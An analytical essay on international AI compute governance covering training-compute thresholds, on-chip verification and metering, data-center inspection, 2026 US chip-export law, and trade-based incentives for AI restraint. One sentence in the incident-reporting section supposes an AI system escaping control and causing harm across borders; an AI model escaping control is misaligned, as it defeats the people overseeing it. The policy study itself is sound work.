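A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement restricts or regulates a training run. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model's developer extra duties.

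To see what this means in chips, suppose that each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, achieves in practice. The time needed to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each:

| Number of chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
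| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

An agreement could instead limit operations per second. Inspectors could check this by counting chips, but the limit would also cover data centers that only run finished models. A limit on total operations is closer to what negotiators care about, but checking it requires knowing what the chips were doing for months.

Either kind of threshold goes out of date. According to Ansari, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Some researchers have proposed raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it do more computation each time someone uses it.

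A lower threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. In the illustration, a data center at that limit would reach 10²⁵ operations in a month. One with a tenth as many chips could reach the same total within ten months and would be much harder to tell apart from an ordinary building.

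### Features that chips could carry

**Location verification** measures how far a chip is from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A slow answer proves little, because the network may have delayed it. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

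Location verification need only show roughly where a chip is, and the chipmaker, a government or an international body could receive the results. The results could reveal that a chip had moved to a forbidden country, but not what it was computing. Verification would prevent the chip's use there only if the chip also shut down when it could not confirm its location.

**Attested records of use** show what a chip has run. The H100 already has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the chip's owner can't read, and can sign statements about the software it is running. A developer could use these statements to show a regulator that it kept a training run below a threshold or carried out a safety test, without handing over the model.

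Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method in which chips save snapshots of a model during training and send a short digital fingerprint of each to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later pick some chips, rerun parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match the fingerprints. This would make false declarations riskier but would not stop a forbidden run in progress. Attested records also have to cover thousands of chips working together, but Ansari reports that current versions do not support work spread over several chips.

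**Metering and licensing** count a chip's operations and make further use depend on permission. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip has 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that works only while the chip's allowance lasts. Either a regulator would renew the allowance, or several governments would have to agree to renew it. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion.

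With an allowance of 10²¹ operations, each chip in the illustration could run for 29 days, and 10,000 of them could perform a total of 10²⁵ operations. The meter counts all operations the same way, so a company answering questions from millions of users would exhaust its allowance as quickly as one training a new model. A regulator who wanted to restrict only training would also need records of how the chips were used. A RAND report describes a less drastic version in which a chip without a valid license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance, so a 29-day training run would take about eight years.

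**Limits on links between chips** are meant to slow training more than everyday use. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange results. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers) at two bytes each, one full exchange involves two terabytes, which would take more than half an hour over a link that carries one gigabyte per second. By comparison, an answer to a user is only a few kilobytes of text.

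*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. In the paper's example, one group alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. This limit would hold back large training runs without anyone having to see a company's code. Inspectors would still have to check that the groups remained separate.

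Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the speed of communication between chips one of the more promising methods, while Ansari doubts that it will work for long. Developers are learning to train with less communication, and startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without affecting other scientific computing.

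**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG)** would combine these functions in a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It would check the data and instructions going in and out, and a protective enclosure would disable the device if it detected tampering. The processor could report only that a chip had followed the rules, or it could block operations that broke them. Governments could update outdated thresholds and other rules without replacing the hardware.

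States would have to trust the design, because a foreign-made security processor, unlike a foreign-made ballast tank, might send information to a foreign government. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an international body would have to set the standard. The body could start from existing commercial designs, but manufacturers develop those quickly, to counter less dangerous threats, and often tie them closely to their own products. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in open designs that any state's experts can examine.

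States that still feared hidden weaknesses could design a new processor together. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the security equipment might raise its cost from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the AI chip, which they think would be tolerable.

### What data centers could be required to do

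With registration, a national regulator or treaty body would know where each large data center is, who owns it and how many AI chips it has. Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would want to know about chip use, because they bill customers by chip type and hours. They could also warn the regulator when a customer approached a usage threshold, although a customer could avoid detection by dividing its work among several companies.

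The operator of a registered data center could then account for how its chips were used. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours in the illustration. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so to rule out a forbidden run, its operator would have to show what the chips did for about 52 percent of that time. Over a year the site has 175 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for 96 percent of them, because the unexplained hours could add up to a single run.

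Inspection access would let outsiders check these declarations by counting the chips, installing cameras to make sure none are removed, and returning at short notice. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on communication, and four include switches that disable chips. But inspections take a lot of labor, and companies and armed forces may not want foreign inspectors near their most valuable computers.

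Power meters would be less intrusive. Training the language model BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts. A meter can show that a large cluster is running, but a climate simulation might produce much the same reading as AI training. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. The operators cooperated in those tests, and Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who were trying to disguise their work.

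A data center laid out for verification would be easier to inspect. Operators could arrange chips in groups, each with its own power meter and few enough outside cables that inspectors could measure all the traffic. They could set aside a secure cluster for rerunning samples of declared work. They could also cut the power to all the chips in a building at once if inspectors could not otherwise rule out a violation. These arrangements are most useful if AI chips are in relatively few places, but only one of the eight proposals calls for moving them into monitored facilities.

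### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The following table sorts the main ones by whether they only reveal what someone does or can also limit it:

| Feature | Effect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Reveals | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records of use | Reveals | Usable now |
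| Power monitoring | Reveals | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Reveals | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Location verification by response time | Reveals | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Attested records and proof of training | Reveals | Needs research and development |
| Metering on the chip | Reveals, or limits if combined with a license | Needs research and development |
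| FlexHEG | Reveals and can limit | Needs research and development |
| Limits on links | Limits | Speculative inside chips, closer to ready if built around them |

Most of the chip and data-center features usable now can reveal conduct but not restrict it. A location report, for example, prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, whereas a segregated ballast tank kept a tanker from mixing ballast with oil even when no inspector was present. Governments can already limit access to computing by imposing export controls and telling cloud companies to refuse customers, but these measures do not depend on a feature of the chip or building.

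Most of the features that limit use require new chips. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop metering and similar mechanisms, which would then need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip production might be less concentrated by then, which would make a common standard harder to impose.

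Chips sold before the new standard would remain a problem even if the number in use grew rapidly. If that number doubled every year, the old chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after four years, with none scrapped. But 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in a month, and that is only 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. An agreement would therefore have to deal with nearly all the old chips through inspection or retrofitting, just as MARPOL gave the owners of old tankers the option of crude oil washing.

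Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that companies could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This is compatible with the longer estimate because early versions would probably be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

No one has shown how well any of these features would resist tampering by a state. Companies designed most existing security features to protect customers from thieves and from each other, but a government may control the building, the staff and the chips. Ansari argues that an agreement should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as inspectors do for nuclear material. Evidence of tampering may be enough for a feature that reveals conduct, if other states find out in time to respond, but it is less reassuring for a feature meant to prevent a dangerous training run.

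### Standards and law at the end of 2026

Formal standards exist for some of the parts. FIPS 140-3, a standard from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines grades of tamper resistance for cryptographic equipment. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published a general framework for one device to prove its condition to another. Neither document specifies what an AI chip should record about a training run or which governments should see the record. The open projects OpenTitan and Caliptra offer designs for security processors that a flexHEG standard could use.

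The nearest thing to a legal standard is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Earlier that month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

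The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes periodic on-site audits as well as software or hardware mechanisms. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the choices as inspections, company statements, and signals a chip sends when it comes online.

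Accounts differ on how much the bill would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a statement from a House committee on China, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea says the bill does not force companies to include location tracking or remote shut-off, and that Commerce could waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness. The definition is loose enough that Commerce could demand location signals or accept audits instead, so both accounts are partly right. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company might have time to prepare for them.

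Even a strict version of the requirement would fall well short of a standard for AI restraint. It covers chips in foreign countries, not those in American data centers, and is meant to show whether anyone has diverted them. It would not limit how much training the chips' lawful owners could do.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had moved in July to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill, and that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. At the end of November, revised texts were circulating and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee also backed the measures on December 3,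 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Chipmakers have moved closer to accepting location checks. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had never put it in writing.

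Nvidia already had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that shows which chips a data center has and where they are. On November 30 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit them. The move covers more than 100,000 processors out of the millions in use, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that a few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken computers with its chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

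The Commerce Department now bases some export controls on the computing capacity of data centers. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, exporters anywhere need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the limit. In the earlier illustration, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

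The Chip Security Act could reveal where exported chips have gone. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that could also keep them from running. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip's owner would have to verify the license before connecting the chip.

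## Whether such a standard would make AI restraint self-reinforcing

American export controls already use access to chips as leverage, but no country can gain access by limiting its own AI. Access depends mostly on where the buyer and its customers have their headquarters. Under two proposals, states that limited or regulated their most capable AI could buy chips and others could not. If this worked as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did, each state that joined would make staying out less attractive for the rest.

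### Who would lose access, and on what condition

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, an International AI Agency would set safeguards for training the most capable models and check whether states followed them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by complying.

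The safeguards would develop from national rules on risk assessments before large training runs, protection against theft, and independent safety tests. A compliant state could therefore keep training frontier models under supervision. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies, without China.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that AI far more capable than people at every mental task would cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach that limit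 in three days. Members would also ban some AI research and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspectors.

Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to non-members. They would also withhold chipmaking machines from non-members. Even between members, sales of those machines would need consent from both the United States and China, because a state might build chip factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent supervised chips in member countries, though MIRI's team suggests that members could end these rentals too.

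| | Condition for access | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| American export rules, December 2026 | Mainly destination, ownership and customers | China and other listed countries, data centers that serve their companies, and some other buyers without a license |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Compliance with an international agency's safeguards | Any state the agency has not found compliant |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Membership, with a cap on training and limits on research | All non-members |

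MIRI's draft would put pressure on states through force and exit conditions as well as trade. As a last resort, it allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities where they believe someone is building superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Barrett's theory of trade restrictions covers only the pressure from access to chips.

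The tanker and CFC cases suggest four questions about these proposals. The answers in the last column are inferences, because neither Belfield nor MIRI's team analyzes a tipping point.

| Question | Tanker standard | CFC trade ban | AI chip standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does using the equipment itself produce the restraint? | Yes, for ballast | No | Only if chips can refuse work |
| Is complying worth more as others comply? | Yes, through access to ports | Yes, through trade | Yes, where members control chips or cloud markets |
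| Can members exclude outsiders cheaply? | Mostly | Yes | Yes while chips are scarce, unless outsiders retaliate |
| Is the gain from staying out smaller than the loss? | Usually, for shipowners | In the end, for every state | Probably for importers, doubtful for the leading states |

### A compliant chip can still train a forbidden model

Segregated tanks alone keep a tanker's ballast clean, but a chip that reports its location can still be used in a training run of any size. Most chip features that would limit training do not exist yet.

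Both proposals therefore depend on governments to restrain AI. Belfield's condition concerns a state's regulations, and the MIRI team's proposal relies heavily on inspectors. This makes them more like the CFC trade ban than the tanker standard, and they share the ban's weakness, since a state can join to keep its trade and then cheat. Scher and Thiergart think that proving nobody is using declared chips for a large training run would be much harder than verifying where the chips are.

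A chip that needed permission to keep working would come closer to a ballast tank, but its owner would have to trust whoever gave the permission. MIRI's team even mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

Features of this kind give a rival a reason not to buy the chip, so the more a chip can do to enforce restraint, the less attractive it may be to the state whose restraint matters most. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Tanker owners had no similar reason to avoid ballast tanks, because a foreign government could not switch the tanks off.

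### What would make compliance more valuable as it spreads

A company gains nothing directly from a usage meter on its own chips when other companies install meters too. The network effects in this industry come from software. Programmers write for the chips that most people use, above all Nvidia's, which makes those chips more useful still. If Nvidia added the required features to all its chips, buyers might accept them for the sake of the software. But the software would attract buyers just as well if the chips lacked them.

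Access to supplies and customers is a more promising source of tipping. Under the American rule of November 2026, an exporter needs records of how a foreign data center checks who its customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data center doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. An operator who can prove where its chips are and who uses them should therefore get new ones more easily. This proof would be more useful if Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands also accepted it, just as a MARPOL certificate became more useful as more ports accepted it.

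Wider adoption would also spread the cost of designing secure chips over more chips. If the design cost $2 billion, it would add $2,000 to the price of each chip if manufacturers sold one million, and $200 if they sold ten million. MIRI's team put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, so the extra cost would fall from about 6 percent of the price to less than 1 percent.

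A trade ban strengthens the outsiders' network as well as the members'. A company that cannot buy American chips becomes a customer for Chinese ones, and its engineers write software for them. Huawei already sells both AI chips and the software to program them. In the formula for the trade ban, outsiders keep trading with each other, and this trade is worth more if one of them can supply the rest.

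China's government has been building that alternative even when American chips were available. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, and that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

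Beijing turned away chips that its companies wanted to buy. This may be partly a bargaining tactic, and several large Chinese internet companies did obtain about 10,000 H200s each. But Beijing may value access to American hardware much less than the hardware's performance would suggest, which could lead to two rival systems, as with color television.

### How cheaply members could exclude outsiders

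The best argument for both proposals is that the AI chip industry is so concentrated. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls. The chip companies are mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a Secure Chips Agreement would need the active support of only a few governments. MIRI's team adds that most AI chips are made with a single generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, which perhaps two or three plants can support.

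Exclusion might not need all of these governments. A maker of advanced chips needs every step in the supply chain, whereas a buyer of CFCs needed only one exporter that still sold them. The Netherlands could block a new factory by withholding lithography machines, even if every other supplier wanted to help. The members also wouldn't have to disrupt ordinary electronics. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

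For now, members can also find other buyers for the chips they withhold. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. Members would lose this advantage if supply caught up with demand. The members of the Montreal Protocol were giving up CFCs anyway, while the United States and its allies want to sell more chips every year.

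A state that regulated AI at home would have another reason to enforce the ban. Belfield argues that members would not tolerate an unregulated "compute haven" that attracted training runs the way a tax haven attracts money. Barrett makes the same argument about CFCs, where fear of leakage made the trade ban credible.

A similar haven already existed, although its purpose was to get around export controls. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, data centers in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a license until November 2026, and Chinese companies could rent them remotely. The November rule on data centers that serve such companies was meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as places where most other buyers now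 need licenses too. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider applications for data centers case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. But it covers chips that are already installed. Operators who serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future supplies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

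But American policy has changed too often to make a long-term threat convincing. The government restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide license requirement, and in May it decided not to enforce the requirement. After Trump's decision on the H200, officials approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026. Less than six months later they tightened the rules again. Chip factories take years to plan and build, so a government has to guess whether it will still have access to foreign chips in ten years. Both the bans and the reversals give China reason to build its own chip industry.

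Retaliation could also make exclusion expensive. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule. China has leverage in critical minerals because it refines most of the world's rare earths. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some semiconductors. It suspended the ban in November 2025. The countries outside the Montreal Protocol had nothing comparable to withhold.

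### Two leading states

The formula for a two-way trade ban can show what these threats would have to achieve. Suppose two states lead in AI, and each can restrain itself or race ahead. A state that restrains itself gives up 6, but its restraint makes both states safer, which is worth 4 to each. F, the private gain from not restraining, is then 6 − 4 = 2. Access to the other state's chips, equipment, materials and markets (T in the formula) is worth 3, and both states lose it if only one restrains itself. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured F or T for AI.

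| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, −2 | 3, 3 |

State 1's payoff comes first in each cell. If both states exercise restraint, neither wants to change course, because racing alone would lower its payoff from 5 to 4. If both race, neither wants to stop alone. The game is a coordination game because T is greater than F. If restraint cost 7.5 instead of 6, F would be 3.5, and each state would race whatever the other did.

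Restraint is never the safer choice in this game. If the other state is equally likely to race or restrain, racing brings 3.5 on average and restraint only 1.5. The difference of 2 equals F and doesn't depend on the value of access, because more valuable access also means a larger loss for a state that restrains alone. With these payoffs, a state should restrain only if it thinks the other is at least 83 percent likely to do so. If T is 10, this threshold falls to 60 percent, but it stays above 50 percent as long as racing alone brings a private gain.

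Existing export controls change the calculation slightly. If the two states have already cut each other off, they get nothing from trade when both race, and a state that restrains alone has no trade left to lose. Access then becomes a reward for mutual restraint. A state should restrain if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, and restraint becomes the safer choice if access is worth more than twice F. Belfield makes the related point that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain chips that current rules deny it. But this would work only if China wanted those chips and believed the offer would last.

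Both states also have to satisfy the condition. China might care more about chips and the machines that make them, while the United States would care about minerals and sales. If either has too little to lose, racing remains its best choice, and the other will expect it to race. The benefits of access to trade come only over years, whereas a state that broke an agreement might gain its advantage in months.

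The most important number is probably F, which depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they think the first country to build a much more capable system will dominate the others, no realistic loss of trade will stop them from racing. If they think that system could kill everyone, racing may not look like a gain. Suppose each state believes its own racing carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would reduce its payoff by 50. Its expected payoff from racing against an unpredictable rival then falls by 5, to −1.5, while restraint still brings 1.5.

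MIRI's team makes much the same assumption about leaders. They concede that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, but expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk. Both governments would then already have a strong reason to restrain themselves, and withholding chips would mainly keep other states from building what the two had given up. Someone who thinks the danger is small should expect restraint to depend mostly on the chip ban, which probably can't sustain it.

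### Old chips and better algorithms

Losing access hurts a state only if it needs new chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling is difficult because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. A company with old hardware falls behind competitors that keep buying the latest chips.

That is true as long as competitors keep training larger models. Under an agreement like MIRI's, however, members would stop doing so, and an outsider could match or overtake them with chips it already had. Several Chinese companies each obtained 10,000 H200s, enough to exceed MIRI's limit in about three days. The better members kept to the agreement, the less an outsider would need new chips, so access to them would lose much of its value just when the agreement most depended on it. A refrigerator maker outside the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, needed a fresh supply of CFCs every year.

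Smuggling adds to the old stock. A case that American prosecutors brought in March 2026 involved about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers with Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at their 2025 price. The real number of chips must be lower because servers contain many other components, but even a tenth as many H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in little more than a month.

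Better algorithms have a similar effect. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips for a month would need only about 120 chips after four years. The team therefore wants to restrict research as well as training. Members could restrict research at home, but an outsider could continue its own and publish the results.

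MIRI's team therefore wants members to find existing chips and bring them under inspection within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Finding every old chip matters less for a standard that aims only to keep most of the industry under ordinary regulation.

### States that buy their chips

Unlike the United States and China, most states have no prospect of leading in AI, so they gain little from refusing safeguards. They also import almost all their chips, and members could exclude them with little risk to themselves because small importers have few ways to retaliate.

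If members control a share s of the supply, access to all of it is worth V, and the safeguards cost F, an importer gains by joining when sV is greater than F. Suppose access is worth 10 and the safeguards cost 1. An importer then gains by joining if members control more than 10 percent of the supply. A handful of governments already control far more than that, so importers might join without waiting to see what other importers do. As China's exports of AI chips grow, s will fall, but in this example importers would still gain by joining as long as it stayed above 10 percent.

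Malaysia may already be responding to pressure of this kind. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The pressure concerned smuggling to China, and Malaysia may have had its own reasons, but the announcement suggests that an importing state will accept new reporting rules when its chip supply is in doubt.

Belfield expects importers without strong regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent the agreement. They might compare it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only a few states keep a dangerous capability. A state that joined under this pressure might do only the minimum. Even if every importer joined, the states with the most capable AI would still have to restrain themselves.

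### Narrower aims that might tip

A standard is more likely to spread if it places little burden on the states that adopt it. Location reporting is the clearest candidate. Belfield suggests starting with a registry of chip sales and transfers that would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia's tracking software already does part of this, though Reuters reports that the company has opposed a law to make location checks compulsory.

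Importing countries would have more reason to require location reports as others did so, because smugglers would move to the countries that did not, making those countries more likely to face American license requirements. Substandard tankers similarly moved to the ports that still accepted them. The comparison is an inference, and it applies to importers that want American chips. China has little reason to let a foreign company know where its data centers are. It might accept a separate registry for its own chips if the other side opened its facilities too. MIRI's team suggests that countries with large AI industries could begin by sharing the locations of their large data centers.

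Security against theft could spread for different reasons. Belfield describes five levels of security defined by RAND, an American research organization, and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company that loses a model to thieves bears much of the loss itself, so it has some reason to improve its security whatever others do. As some companies improve theirs, thieves are likely to concentrate on the others, which gives those companies more reason to improve too.

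But better security could make restraint harder. A state gains less from racing ahead if its rival can soon steal the results, so good security raises F, the private gain from racing alone. Better security would help an agreement only if states combined it with monitoring. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a model cannot leave a data center, inspectors can watch how people use it there.

Incident reporting comes closest to a true network effect, because each state can learn from every other state's accidents. Suppose the effort and embarrassment of writing candid reports amount to a loss of 3 units a year for a state, and each other member's reports bring it a benefit of 0.5 units a year. If only members can read the reports, a state gains from joining once more than six others have joined. In a group of 20 states, that is less than half of the other 19, so joining is also the safer choice.

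Members could exclude outsiders by not sending them the reports, without losing any trade. But they would probably still warn everyone about the most dangerous incidents, since an AI system that escaped control in one country could cause harm in another. If outsiders received these warnings, and each other member added only 0.2 a year to the benefit of membership, joining would not be worthwhile until more than 15 others had joined.

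MIRI's team includes several measures of this kind in a possible path towards its agreement. The United States and China would first set up hotlines and secure channels between officials. Later they would exchange confidential information every year about their most dangerous AI systems and notify each other before training or releasing models above an agreed size. Each notice would give a rival useful information, so neither state would want to keep sending notices if the other stopped. But a state that stopped would soon lose the other's notices too. A state would also give up very little by trying the exchange, compared with stopping training.
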